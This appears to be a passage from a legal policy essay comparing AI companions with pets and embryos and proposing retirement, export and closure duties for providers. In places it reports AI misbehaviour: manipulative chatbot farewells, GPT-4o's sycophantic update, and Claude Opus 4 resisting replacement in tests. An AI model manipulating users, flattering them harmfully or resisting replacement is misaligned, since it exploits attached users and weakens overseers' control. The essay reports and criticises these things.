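Dogs feel pain, but whether an AI system can experience anything is unresolved, as Cheong acknowledges. She writes that if an AI companion could have experiences, the law would have to address the companion's own interests, such as continuing to exist and keeping its character intact.

Cruelty laws depend most directly on suffering. Black (2023), in *Specialty*, an article on how American law classifies pets, points out that every state punishes cruelty to animals, even by their owners, so a man who loses a video game may smash his controller but not hurt his dog. Minnesota requires outdoor dog shelters to keep out wind and moisture. Rules like these would serve no purpose for an AI companion if it feels nothing.

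Sentience, the capacity to feel, explains much less of the rest of pet law. New York's custody provision leaves out farm animals, although pigs, like dogs, can suffer. Tennessee's law on grief covers only dogs and cats. The Illinois Act covers any animal its owner regards as a pet, so the owner's attitude can decide whether the Act applies.

Black describes Cedar, a goat that a Californian girl called Jessica Long raised for a county fair, which auctioned him for meat. He walked on a leash and ran to her like a puppy, so her family hid him on a farm in another county. Law enforcement officers found him and seized him on the fair's instructions, and he was slaughtered. Cedar could suffer as much as any pet, but officials treated him as livestock. His case is also a warning to people with AI companions, because Jessica's love for him did not defeat somebody else's contractual claim to him.

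These examples show that sentience isn't enough to earn an animal special treatment. It might still be necessary, since these laws cover only animals. Testing that would require finding something that can't feel but that judges treat as more than ordinary property.

### Frozen embryos and "specialty property"

Black's article gives an example. When Junior and Mary Sue Davis divorced, she wanted the embryos they had frozen during fertility treatment, and he did not want to become a father. In 1992 the Tennessee Supreme Court held that the embryos were, strictly speaking, neither persons nor property, but belonged to an "interim category" and deserved "special respect because of their potential for human life". In 2001, however, customs officials classified seven frozen embryos from Zimbabwe as animal products not specified elsewhere.

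Black proposes a new legal category, "specialty property", for both embryos and pets. To qualify, a thing must be living and "perhaps" sentient, impossible to replicate, and valuable mainly because of its owner's relationship with it. The *Mona Lisa* doesn't qualify because it isn't alive, and a nearly extinct plant, though alive and rare, doesn't qualify because nobody values it for a relationship.

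The law can compensate people for the distress of losing something that was not sentient. Frozen embryos have no nervous system, but after a storage tank failed at a San Francisco fertility clinic in 2018, a federal jury awarded five patients nearly $15 million for pain, suffering and emotional distress. The Medlens received nothing for their grief over their dog Avery, even though dogs are sentient.

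The comparison with embryos gives people with AI companions only limited help. The Tennessee judges relied on the embryos' potential for human life, and the San Francisco patients had lost a chance to have children. An AI companion involves neither, so the embryo cases don't show that attachment alone is enough, even though they show that the law doesn't always require sentience.

Black's test would exclude an AI companion because it isn't alive. Yet she also writes that property is special chiefly because of the owner's relationship with it, and she gives little reason for requiring that it be alive as well. One possible reason is to exclude wedding rings and teddy bears. The New York judge in the 1979 dog funeral case distinguished dogs from heirlooms on a different ground, noting that an heirloom "does not respond to human stimulation". An AI companion does respond, as a dog does, though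 like an heirloom it isn't alive.

For a rule that lets Ruth keep a copy of her conversations with Juno, sentience doesn't matter, because the rule protects Ruth.

### The company inside the relationship

Cheong's main objection to treating an AI companion as a partner is that its provider is a third party to the relationship. Brad thinks of his relationship with his companion, Amer, as one between two parties, but the company Dotori updates her personality, decides what she may say and can shut her down. Dotori's role differs from that of a government regulating marriage from outside, because Dotori can change one of the partners.

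Pet owners face nothing similar. A dog would be in Amer's position only if its breeder could change its temperament overnight, listen to whatever the owner told the dog, and take the dog back.

Cheong expects companies to exploit this power. The more Brad confides in Amer, the more Dotori can learn about what makes him anxious and when he is vulnerable. A cheaper rival might sell such information to insurers or political campaigns, or offer a free companion that steers conversations towards products. *The Limits of Artificial Companionship* (2026) challenges the spread of advertising inside companion apps, where people expect intimacy and trust. Friends and in-laws may notice when one spouse is controlling the other, but nobody in Brad's life is well placed to notice what Dotori does.

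A user can avoid some of this by running a model on her own computer. Robert Mahari of Stanford's CodeX Center, interviewed in *AI Companions and the Law* (Hendrix, 2025), said that such models were getting better and that one person could hand another a memory drive with a companion on it. Cheong replies that the developer's choices remain in the model's weights, so the developer is still a third party to the relationship, only a more distant one. She is right, but a breeder's choices also shape a dog's temperament, and people don't usually think of the breeder as part of the relationship. Her objection applies fully only to companions that a company hosts, which are the kind most people have.

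A commercial motive doesn't distinguish an AI companion from a dog, because companies profit from love for pets too. Breeders have long selected dogs for looks and temperaments that people find endearing, sometimes in ways that harm the dogs, as with pugs and other flat-faced breeds that often struggle to breathe. But a provider keeps control of an AI companion for as long as the relationship lasts, while a breeder normally has no control once the buyer takes the puppy home.

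Pet law is of limited use for AI companions because the company that provides the model can change it. When Travis and Murray fought over their dog Joey, neither could change his character, and a judge could settle the whole dispute. If a judge settled a dispute between Owen and Ruth over an AI companion, OpenAI could still replace the model the next day.

### Dependence by design

Mahari also told Hendrix that an AI companion may be the first kind of relationship that involves no giving. People give something to their friends and their pets, but a chatbot supplies whatever users want and never gets tired of them. He worries that someone who grows used to this could lose the ability to relate deeply to other people. Huntington, who took part in the same discussion, added that people become closer by hurting each other and then making up, and that users don't get to do this with an AI companion.

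Many users probably believe that they give their companions something. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) quotes a Replika user who realised that his companion's existence depended on him. He had read that deleting his account would erase her, and he wanted to be sure that she could go on if he ever became unable to talk to her. Other users described guilt about abandoning a companion, and some companions made this worse by replying that they were hurt or afraid. In the 1990s, children became distressed when their Tamagotchis, pocket-sized digital pets, died of neglect.

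The users do give time, attention and worry, though the companion may not need any of it. A dog benefits from its walk, but if Juno feels nothing, Ruth's reassurance doesn't benefit Juno and may mainly benefit the provider by keeping Ruth in the app.

Some of an AI companion's apparent need is there to hold the user's attention. Columbia University's *The Law of Attachment* describes a 2025 study of 1,200 chatbot farewells, led by Julian De Freitas. More than a third contained emotionally manipulative tactics, such as "I exist solely for you", and users who saw such messages stayed longer and disclosed more. A dog may also whine when its owner leaves, but a company can't test different whines to find which best keeps the owner at home, as it can with a chatbot's messages.

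A judge should therefore be careful about treating heavy use of an AI companion as proof of a valuable bond. Ruth's six years of walking the Labrador are good evidence that she cared for it, but spending six hours a day with Juno might show devotion or only that the provider had made Juno hard to leave.

Dependence is a poor reason to refuse users protection when a company withdraws a companion, though. A doctor who thinks a patient has become too reliant on a drug often reduces the dose gradually. A company that has encouraged people to rely on its product has a similar reason to give them time to adjust, even if they would have been better off without it.

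### Copies, restorations and what counts as a loss

A dog's death is permanent. A company can clone the dog, but the clone won't remember the owner. An AI companion's memories can be copied, and its provider can bring back an old model, as Luka did with Replika and OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

This makes it hard to say how unique a companion is. Hundreds of thousands of people may have talked to the same GPT-4o, so the model itself would fail Black's requirement that specialty property be impossible to replicate. Ruth's two years of conversations with Juno are more distinctive, but she can copy them. Her best answer is that if only OpenAI has the model and won't restore it, she can't in practice replace the complete companion.

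Copying also lets a court measure a loss in a way that would make no sense for a dog. Suppose Owen and Ruth separate after two years with Juno and each keep a copy. They talk to their copies for another year, and then a fault at the provider erases Ruth's. Owen's copy still has the memories from the first two years, so with his consent the provider could rebuild most of what Ruth had. She would permanently lose one year out of three. She would probably refuse a full copy of Owen's current Juno, because its memories from the past year would be of conversations with him.

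An AI companion's identity can change while all its records stay intact. Cheong describes a 2022 documentary about a Chinese woman who fell in love with a Replika character. The companion asked her to change its gender setting. When she did, its identity changed, and she mourned it. Her grief was real, but nothing had died, no data was missing and the provider had not withdrawn anything. If the law treated every change of identity as a loss, a court would have to decide whether she had caused this one herself.

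Because an AI companion can be copied, courts may have a better remedy than money when the provider is responsible for the loss. A judge could order the provider to restore deleted records, which would often undo most of the harm. The Medlens asked for damages because no court could return their dog, Avery.

Copying makes it much harder to give the companion rights of its own. If Juno had a right to continue, each of her copies might have one too, and Ruth could create a hundred claimants in an afternoon. Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, raises a related problem that doesn't arise with a dog. A chatbot is an interface to a model that runs across large data centres, so it isn't clear whether the legal person would be the character or the model behind it.

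### The argument over marriage

Marriage is the fullest recognition anyone has proposed for an AI companion. Cheong rejects it even on the assumption that Amer, Brad's AI companion, is safe, reliable and superintelligent. Her first reason is that marriage, same-sex or otherwise, joins families as well as individuals. In-laws share holidays, care for one another in illness and help in financial trouble. Amer has no relatives, and her relationship with Brad has tended to replace his human connections.

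The obvious objection is that two people without living relatives may still marry. Cheong answers that such a couple have friends, colleagues and neighbours who expect them to care for each other. This answer is only partly convincing, because registrars don't ask whether a couple will be sociable, and two recluses may marry. The institution of marriage exists because of what it usually does for society, but couples have never had to show that their own marriage will do the same.

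Her argument about leaving is stronger. A human spouse's decision to stay has meaning because the spouse could leave. Amer can't leave, so Brad is paying for a service, however much he loves her. This argument fits the legal requirement that both spouses consent. It would weaken if a future companion could refuse a user and go elsewhere, but Cheong would still object that a corporation controlled one of the spouses.

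Neither argument counts against more modest protection. A dog can't consent to live with its owner and doesn't connect the owner to another family. Those are reasons not to let people marry dogs, but they don't justify denying Nan DeBlase damages for watching a car kill Duke. Cheong draws a similar distinction, rejecting marriage and its equivalents but favouring targeted protections such as privacy for companion records.

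She also doesn't rule out every form of legal personhood for AI. Corporations became legal persons to make commerce easier, and some rivers became legal persons so that human guardians could go to court for them. In Juno's case, a duty on her provider would probably serve any such purpose better than personhood would, at least while there is no good evidence that Juno can suffer.

### Starting from people's attachment

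In Huntington's view, a relationship with an AI companion counts as a relationship because the user experiences it as one. She draws on changes in family law. Protection from domestic violence once covered only spouses, and lawmakers later extended it to people who live together or are dating.

She wants to borrow family law's concern with power. If the state stays out of an unequal relationship, the stronger party keeps control, and with an AI companion that party is the technology company. She doesn't propose letting users sue under family law, and she concedes that it mostly ignores friendship, which may be the closest human parallel to a relationship with an AI.

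She was more cautious about treating companions as persons when she spoke to Columbia University than in her article. She said she was not calling for chatbots to be treated like spouses, siblings or children, and that users are "actually in a relationship with a tech company". That relationship is a better basis for law, because a company can bear legal duties.

Long before chatbots became popular companions, Kate Darling, a specialist in human-robot interaction at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked whether people's habit of projecting emotions onto robots could lead to limited legal protection for the robots, modelled on animal abuse laws (*Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots*, 2012). Robohub's *Giving rights to robots with Kate Darling* (2013) mentions a conference session she organised in which people tortured toy robot dinosaurs called Pleos. The strength of the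 emotional reaction seems to have been a surprise.

Darling offered two reasons for protecting such robots. The first is that people protect animals partly because they bond with them. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Should Robots Have Rights?*, she argued that people see an attack on an animal as an attack on those who love it. The second comes from the philosopher Immanuel Kant, who thought that cruelty to animals makes a person hard towards humans too. Zuckerman (2013), in *Kate Darling on robot ethics*, notes that some American states investigate possible child abuse when they receive a report of animal abuse in the same home.

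The argument about bonds applies well to AI companions. If Owen deletes Juno to hurt Ruth, he has attacked Ruth, who may already be able to sue him. The argument about cruelty is weaker. Animal abuse and child abuse may occur together because some people are already violent, in which case the link wouldn't show that insulting a chatbot makes anyone worse. A ban on mistreating one's own AI companion would also mean policing private conversations, and could make people afraid to delete a companion they no longer wanted.

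Darling's 2012 analysis was descriptive, and she made legal protection depend on whether society wanted it. She has since broadened the comparison with animals in her book *The New Breed*, in which she argues that people would be better prepared for the future if they thought of robots and AI as being like animals (Corbyn, 2021, *AI ethicist Kate Darling*).

### Does protecting a bond lead to legal status?

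Ehrett, a lawyer who has worked for the Federal Trade Commission and the Senate Judiciary Committee, worries that existing legal analogies will lead to AI personhood. The first of two routes he describes is by analogy to corporations, which already have free speech rights. In the Florida case over a teenager's suicide, Character.AI's lawyers argued that the First Amendment protects speech, "not just human speakers". The judge said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

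The other argument for AI legal personhood draws on animal cases. In the mid-2010s the Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal welfare group, asked New York courts to release two chimpanzees, Kiko and Tommy, as unlawfully detained persons. It cited their self-awareness, planning and communication. An appeals court refused because chimpanzees can't bear legal duties or answer for their actions. Ehrett thinks lawyers could list similar abilities for AI systems and would have far more funding.

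He expects personhood to make it harder to hold AI companies liable for harm. It could also make the companies custodians of their systems' interests. This second danger matters especially to anyone attached to a companion, because a provider could oppose a user's request for a copy by claiming to speak for the companion.

Ehrett would rather treat AI systems as tools, partly because he believes they predict words without understanding them. His legal conclusion doesn't depend on that belief, since dogs understand a good deal and are still property.

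The history of pet law suggests that protecting a person's bond with something does not tend to turn that thing into a legal person. The Massachusetts colony passed a law against cruelty to animals in 1641, and New York made it a crime to maliciously abuse one's own animals in 1829. Pet trusts and custody rules followed much later, and American pets are still property. Black notes that Rhode Island's cruelty law refers to an animal's "guardian", and that Spain and Portugal now describe animals as sentient beings. These changes of wording can matter to judges, but they haven't enabled animals to own property.

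Protective laws build on one another. In *DeBlase*, for example, Maslow drew on New York's pet custody and pet trust statutes, but he gave the new right to Nan, not to the dog, Duke.

The chimpanzee cases also had little to do with protecting a bond. The lawyers argued from the animals' abilities, and they wanted to free Kiko and Tommy from the people who kept them. In 2016 an Argentine judge did recognise a chimpanzee called Cecilia as a legal person, and ordered her transfer from a zoo to a sanctuary. Personhood might similarly free an AI companion from its user. If Juno were a person, Ruth might need Juno's consent to edit her memories or switch her off, and Juno might be entitled to refuse to talk to Ruth at all.

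Frozen embryos are a less reassuring precedent. Black describes an Ohio couple who asked a court to declare their lost embryos persons after a clinic's storage tank failed. The court dismissed the claim, but in February 2024 Alabama's Supreme Court ruled that frozen embryos counted as children under the state's wrongful death law. The judges based the ruling on their view that an embryo is an unborn child, not on the parents' attachment. Still, the ruling shows that something can move from a middle category to a higher one quite suddenly when enough people already believe it belongs there, and many users believe something similar about their AI companions.

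The history of pets may also be a poor guide because no large industry stood to gain from making dogs legal persons. Cheong fears that judges will decide one sympathetic case after another until further recognition seems natural. She also points out that AI companions are spreading much faster than earlier changes in personhood did. She therefore wants legislators to act first.

Some legislators have proposed to rule out AI personhood by statute. Careful drafting of the protections would also help, and the pet trust, which only a human can enforce, is a good model. A law that gave Ruth a right to notice and a copy of her records would not invite an argument about what Juno is, as a law that gave Juno a right to continue would.

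## What the comparison means for regulating providers of AI companions

Legislators could entitle Ruth to notice and a copy of her records without deciding what Juno is, but so far they have focused on other dangers. Twelve American states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found that all twelve require providers to disclose that the chatbot is a machine and to respond when a user mentions suicide. Most add protection for minors, and several stop chatbots from posing as therapists. None of the common themes the paper identifies concerns the loss of a companion.

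### What companion chatbot laws require

The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Law | Status | What providers must do |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Disclose that the chatbot is not human if a user could be misled; keep a protocol against suicide and self-harm content; report on it yearly from July 2027 |
| California's SB 1119 | Signed 10 September 2026; main duties start 1 July 2027 | For under-18s, turn off long-term memory and cap daily use at two hours unless a parent changes the settings; take steps to prevent romantic talk; assess risks to children before releasing or substantially changing a chatbot |
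| New York's first law | In force since 5 November 2025 | Refer suicidal users to a crisis service; remind users regularly that the companion is not human |
| New York's second law | Signed 28 October 2026; starts 1 January 2027 | Keep twelve kinds of feature away from under-18s, including any suggestion of a personal relationship |
| Utah's HB 452 | In force since May 2025 | For mental health chatbots, disclose that they are machines and, with some exceptions, not sell what users tell them |
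| China's interim measures | In force since 15 July 2026 | Assess safety before launch, and again on reaching 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly users |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives humanlike responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". A user injured by a violation can sue for the greater of actual losses or $1,000 per violation. New York's first law on AI companions, reproduced in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), leaves enforcement to the attorney general, who can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Neither law mentions the retirement or export of companions, or the closure of a service. The New York law could therefore penalize a provider for omitting the reminder required every three hours, but not for suddenly deleting a five-year-old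 companion.

Utah's law is narrower and applies only to mental health chatbots, so it would usually not cover a companion that someone uses for romance. Ungovr's *Utah* lists the law among several 2025 amendments to the state's AI rules.

California's SB 1119, also known as Adam's Law, comes closest to regulating the loss of an AI companion. Before a provider releases a "substantial modification", meaning an update that materially changes how the chatbot works or performs, it must assess the risks to children, including severe emotional harm (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). Moving children from an old model to a new one would probably require this assessment. But the assessment covers only harms a child suffers from using a chatbot, so the provider would mostly be checking whether the new model was safe. A provider that closed the service altogether would have no new model to assess.

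SB 1119 also repeals SB 243's duties towards minors, such as a reminder every three hours to take a break. The repeal seems to take effect in January 2027, six months before the replacement duties begin.

The newest laws will end or change many relationships. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), a provider that knows a user is under 18 must not let its chatbot imply that it has a personal relationship with the user, or use personal matters the user mentioned more than twelve hours ago or in an earlier session. A sixteen-year-old who has talked to the same companion for a year may find on New Year's Day that it no longer seems to know her. This is deliberate, as Governor Kathy Hochul promised that minors would no longer have chatbots "that pretend to be their friends, boyfriends and girlfriends" (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*).

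Hochul may well be right about teenagers, but the law takes effect 65 days after she signed it and does not require providers to warn teenagers or help them save their conversations. The Replika users who grieved in 2023 were reacting to a similar change. Teenagers who lose a companion in January may need the crisis referrals that New York already requires, but the companion that would have made the referral will have changed.

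### Federal, European and Chinese rules

Congress has not passed a comparable law. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children. Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety* describes a December 2025 White House executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold federal money from states with onerous ones. The order can't repeal a state law by itself.

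The European Union's AI Act bans systems that manipulate people, or exploit their vulnerabilities, in ways likely to cause significant harm. It also requires that people be told when they are dealing with a machine. Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) reported in the spring that EU negotiators had agreed to amend the Act, and The National Law Review reported in July that the amendments were in force. The amendments postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

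An older European law, the 2019 directive on digital content and services, is more useful to someone losing a companion, though it was not written for AI. If a supplier changes a continuing service in a way that leaves a customer more than slightly worse off, it must tell her reasonably in advance. She can then cancel without charge, unless the supplier lets her keep the old version at no extra cost. After cancelling, she can generally retrieve material she created. The right to cancel does little for someone who wants to keep her companion, but the directive shows that legislators have already accepted that a harmful change to ordinary software calls for a warning.

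Five government agencies issued China's measures, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) lists emotional dependence among the risks behind them. ByteDance and Alibaba responded by closing their users' characters, but only ByteDance gave people time to save their conversations. Whatever the measures require when characters are closed, they did not produce a consistent practice.

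### Laws against AI personhood and marriage

Some legislators worry that a court might recognise the companion itself as a legal person. Idaho enacted a law against AI personhood in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. *Proposed State AI Law Update* (JD Supra, 2026) reports that Tennessee's legislature passed one in April 2026, and *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (AI Law Wiki, 2026) reports that the governor signed it. Oklahoma's House approved a bill by 94 votes to 2. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports that a Kentucky legislator announced another in September.

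Marriage is part of the motive for state bills that deny AI personhood. Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* quotes the Oklahoma sponsor, Cody Maynard, on "stories of people trying to marry AI companions". He thinks AI should have no more rights than a hammer. The Ohio sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, is at least as concerned about blame. In Route Fifty's *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (2025), he says courts must be able to hold the human responsible, "not some machine that somebody hid behind".

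Claggett's House Bill 469, which was still in committee in April 2026, is one of the most detailed bills. It would declare that AI systems are not sentient and have no consciousness or "similar traits of living beings". According to *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025), an AI system also could not be a spouse or domestic partner, or hold any similar status, and an attempt to marry one would be void. It could not run a company, own property or bear liability.

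A bill like this would leave most protection for the human user intact. The rights to notice and export would belong to Ruth, and she could have them even if Juno could not own property or marry. Pet trusts are good evidence of this. Idaho and Utah deny personhood to animals in the same laws that deny it to AI, yet people in both states can still set up trusts for their pets.

Careless wording could still hurt users. The Ohio bill assigns assets associated with an AI system to whoever is responsible for its development, deployment or operation. If Ruth asked for Juno's stored memories, OpenAI might argue that they belong to OpenAI under the bill. She could reply that she operates Juno, but the bill also makes users and owners responsible for harm an AI system causes, so winning that argument could leave her liable for harm Juno causes. A sentence reserving users' rights in their own conversations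 would remove the problem.

The declaration that AI is not sentient could also affect a contract claim. If Brad, the novelist in Cheong's example, sued over the loss of his companion, Amer, the company could cite the declaration as proof that Amer had never returned Brad's affection. Legislators who only want to keep humans liable can do so without deciding whether AI is sentient.

In *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), Tony Rost makes the related criticism that none of these laws has an expiry date or requires anyone to review the science. He suggests that they lapse after ten years unless legislators renew them. This limit would be a sensible precaution for the AI systems, but users' rights to notice and export should not wait for it.

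### Notice before retirement

Animal shelters already have a duty similar to giving notice. Many American states make them hold a stray for several days before they can rehome it or put it down, so that its owner has a chance to claim it.

The duty to warn users of AI companions should fall on the company whose service they signed up for. Many of these companies rent their model from a larger developer, which would have to warn them in time for them to warn users.

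Sixty days' notice before a provider retires a companion model seems reasonable. This is four times what OpenAI gave before it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and less than ByteDance allowed. A provider that plans ahead would pay only for the announcement. One that wanted to stop sooner would have to pay to keep the model running for the rest of the notice period. For a model that costs $3 million a year to run, the full sixty days would cost about $490,000.

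A provider could avoid the notice duty by never formally retiring anything. It could put a different model behind the same name in the menu, or limit subscribers to three messages a day. California's definition of a substantial modification would cover replacing the model, but it might also cover routine updates, which providers make too often to give sixty days' notice of each. Legislators could require full notice when a provider replaces a model, removes a character or sharply cuts access, and shorter notice for smaller changes that are likely to alter a companion's personality.

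Providers may also argue that their product is not a companion. New York's first law excludes systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help, and OpenAI could say this describes ChatGPT, where Rae fell in love with Barry. In *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, the Future of Privacy Forum expects similar uncertainty about general-purpose systems under California's SB 243. Companies are also trying to influence the definitions before bills pass. McQue (2026) reports in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* that they want state safety rules to exempt some of their key products.

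New York's second law has a better definition, which covers any generative AI that holds an ongoing conversation and exempts customer service and productivity tools only if they can't discuss anything else. Such a broad definition would make some duties very burdensome for providers, but not a duty to give notice, because announcing the retirement of a general assistant takes little effort even if most users don't care.

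### A copy of the conversations and persona

Providers would be responsible for exporting records because they store them. The files are small; Li Linlin's two years of conversation with her AI boyfriend, about 700,000 words, would take up only a few megabytes. Most of the cost would be in building the tool and checking that the person asking is the user, since a blackmailer or jealous partner could use a stolen copy against the user.

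Under California's SB 1119, a provider that learns a child has died or seriously harmed herself because of conversations with its chatbot must keep the relevant records "in a usable and exportable form" for at least three years. The same wording would suit a duty to let adults export their ordinary conversations. Privacy law already lets Californians ask many companies for the personal information they hold, and lets Europeans move data they have provided from one service to another, but neither right was designed to let someone rebuild a companion.

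A reluctant provider could hand over thousands of screenshots, or a transcript without the summaries its software uses as memory. It might also claim that the hidden instructions behind a character are a trade secret. The law should therefore require providers to hand over the transcript, the saved memories and any persona instructions the user wrote, all in a common file format.

Claims are harder to settle when another user wrote the character. Xiaojing, the graduate student who talked to such a character for 673 days, had a fair claim to her own messages and the character's replies, but perhaps not to the text the other user had written to create him. The law could let her export that text for private use unless its author objects. The author would lose little and could withhold any personal details they had put into the character.

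### A period with both models

Besides telling users when the old model will be withdrawn, a provider can offer a transition period in which both models are available. A user can then move her persona instructions to the new model, compare the replies and go back to the old model on a bad day. For a disabled user, this period is also the only time when her doctor can test whether she needs the old model.

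This duty would cost more than notice or export. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) states that the cost and complexity of keeping models available rise roughly in line with the number of models. A provider that replaces its model every four months would run an average of one and a half models if it had to keep each old one for two months, and four if it had to keep each for a year. Legislators should therefore choose a short overlap, which could run during the sixty days of notice so that providers don't pay for two separate periods.

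A cheaper version would make the old model available only at certain times, but commenters on *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* disagreed about how much this would save. One thought most of the cost came from computing for millions of users, so running a model once a month would cost almost nothing. Another thought occasional access would cost most of what continuous access does. A legislator should ask providers for figures before setting how long access must last.

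The easiest way to evade this duty is to send conversations to the new model while the menu still shows the old one. GPT-4o users complained about this. The provider could still switch models for safety, but it should tell the user each time, so that she and a regulator can see how often it happens.

### When the provider itself closes

A careful pet owner names someone to take the animal and leaves money for its care. A provider could similarly set aside money for its own closure or arrange for another company to take over.

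This matters most for small companion apps. OpenAI can still run an export tool after it retires a model, but a start-up that goes bankrupt may switch off its servers the same day. Suppose an app has 50,000 subscribers who pay $20 a month, and it costs $2 a month to serve each of them. A fund that kept the app running for three months would need $300,000, or 2.5% of a year's revenue.

The money would have to sit in a separate trust, or the company's creditors would take it. A corporate group could also put its app in a subsidiary with no assets, but New York's second law lets a court make affiliated companies pay if they arranged their structure to avoid liability. The Ohio personhood bill has a similar clause for parent companies that deliberately underfund a subsidiary.

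Legislators would do better to require a fund that pays for an orderly closure than to promise users that somebody will keep their companions running. A company that takes over a companion app receives its users' most intimate conversations, which it might want for advertising, whereas a friend who takes in a dead woman's dog doesn't receive everything she told it. If an app does change hands, each user should have to agree before her records move, and if she doesn't answer, the old provider should delete them after the export period. Even with users' consent, the new company might have no licence to use the old model.

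### What providers have promised voluntarily

On 4 November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included users' attachment to particular models, research, and the possibility that models have interests. It did not promise that anyone could go on using them. On its current retirement page, *Model deprecations*, the company repeats the commitment but says only that it hopes to make past models available again at some point.

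Anthropic went further for Claude Opus 3, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. It retired the model on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying subscribers, partly because many users loved it. It has not committed to doing the same for other models. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the writer thezvi called the original promise a step beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies. OpenAI's nearest equivalent is Altman's loose promise to give notice before withdrawing GPT-4o.

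A lost model can't be restored without its weights, so keeping them matters. Ordinary commercial storage for a few terabytes costs at most a few hundred dollars a month, though guarding the files against theft costs more. Legislators could reasonably require large providers to keep the weights for several years, so that a court or later management could reverse a bad decision.

But the promise gives users little protection. It lasts only as long as the company, and some users would need it most when the company closes. Anthropic can also change its policy, and a user who has no access today has little to enforce. A statutory duty would last longer than either the promise or agency guidance, which officials can withdraw, as HUD did with its notices on support animals.

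### When the companion is dangerous

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o agree with almost anything users told it, including things that could harm them. It began reversing the update within days. A right to an unchanged companion, or to sixty days' notice of any change, would have required OpenAI to leave the faulty version running into the summer.

Two of the largest losses described so far also followed action by regulators: Replika's change, which stemmed from concern about children, and the Chinese closures. In both cases, a strong right to continuity would have put users in conflict with the authorities. Such a right could also conflict with a court order. Under New York's second law, a judge can order a company to destroy data it obtained unlawfully and any algorithm trained on that data. A company could not both obey that order and meet an absolute duty to keep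 the weights.

Attached users may also resist a safety change politically. More than 21,000 people signed the petition to keep GPT-4o, while families were suing over harm they blamed on chatbots. Providers could encourage such resistance. In 2024 TikTok urged its users to phone Congress about a bill that threatened the app, and they overwhelmed some offices with calls. A companion app could make the same appeal through a character the user regards as a girlfriend. Anthropic reports that in fictional test scenarios its model Claude Opus 4 argued against being replaced, and turned to harmful behaviour when the testers left it no other option. Legislators should stop companions from asking users to campaign for them, much as SB 1119 stops them from telling children that a purchase is needed to keep the relationship going.

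Users should still get protection, because most retirements are not emergencies. The law could let a provider act at once if waiting would expose people to a serious and specific danger, or if a court or regulator ordered it to. The provider would have to give a regulator its reasons within a week and publish a summary. Users would keep their right to export their records unless the records themselves were unlawful.

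The past cases give a rough test of this exception.

| Event | Would waiting have been dangerous? | What the rule would require |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattering update, April 2025 | Yes | Immediate reversal |
| Replika's change, February 2023 | For children, yes; for adults, probably not | Immediate limits for anyone who might be a child, notice for adults |
| GPT-4o's first removal, August 2025 | Unlikely, since OpenAI restored it within days | Full notice |
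| GPT-4o's retirement, February 2026 | Unlikely, since business customers kept it until April | Full notice |
| Chinese companies' closures, summer 2026 | No; the authorities had adopted the measures 96 days before they took effect | Full notice |

Providers would be tempted to describe every model retirement as a safety measure. Requiring them to give written reasons would help, because a company that calls a model too dangerous for its subscribers would have to explain why it still sells the model to software developers.

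An exception for existing users would be much worse. Replika's developer, Luka, made such an exception when it restored the old version for earlier users, which was kind and probably good for business. But if a model is dangerous because it encourages dependence, the people who already depend on it are at greatest risk.

### Product liability or family law as a guide

Product liability, which Gordon-Tapiero favours, is the more practical guide for dealing with dangerous behaviour. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating AI Companions* summarises her approach as giving AI companies a duty of care. Courts already hear claims about defective products and don't need to wait for a new agency. The threat of damages also applies to design choices that a legislator might not think to list.

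Product liability does little for someone whose AI companion has been discontinued. It usually leads companies to fix a dangerous product or take it off the market. A provider that fears lawsuits over dependence will therefore want to retire the companion quickly, and attached users will then lose it without any help.

Huntington starts from the relationship and draws three lessons from family law: that the law should limit the technology company's power, that the state has an interest in whether relationships are good for people, and that people who offer therapy should need expertise and a licence. She also raises harder questions, such as whether a therapy bot should have to report child abuse and whether governments should encourage AI companionship at all. She expects rules for minors to win wider support than rules for adults, and looks to the states more than to Congress. Events in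 2026 support her view: California's Senate passed SB 1119 by 39 votes to 0, and New York's second law protects only minors.

Family law is also the better guide to how a companion service should end, because family judges spend much of their time on divorce. They let people leave a marriage but regulate how they do it. In California a divorce can't become final for at least six months, and during that time a judge can decide who uses the house and who pays the bills. Similar rules for AI companions would let a provider end the service, but require it to give users notice, a way to export their data and a transition period.

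The analogy between a provider and a spouse who leaves is limited, because the spouse has interests that a judge must respect, such as her safety and her freedom to choose whom she lives with. A provider's main interest is money, so legislators can require more of it.

The two approaches can work together, as long as judges don't treat a provider's good conduct when ending a service as evidence that the companion was safe. For example, a company that gives users sixty days' notice before a shutdown should still be held responsible if its chatbot encouraged a suicide.

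### The case against more regulation

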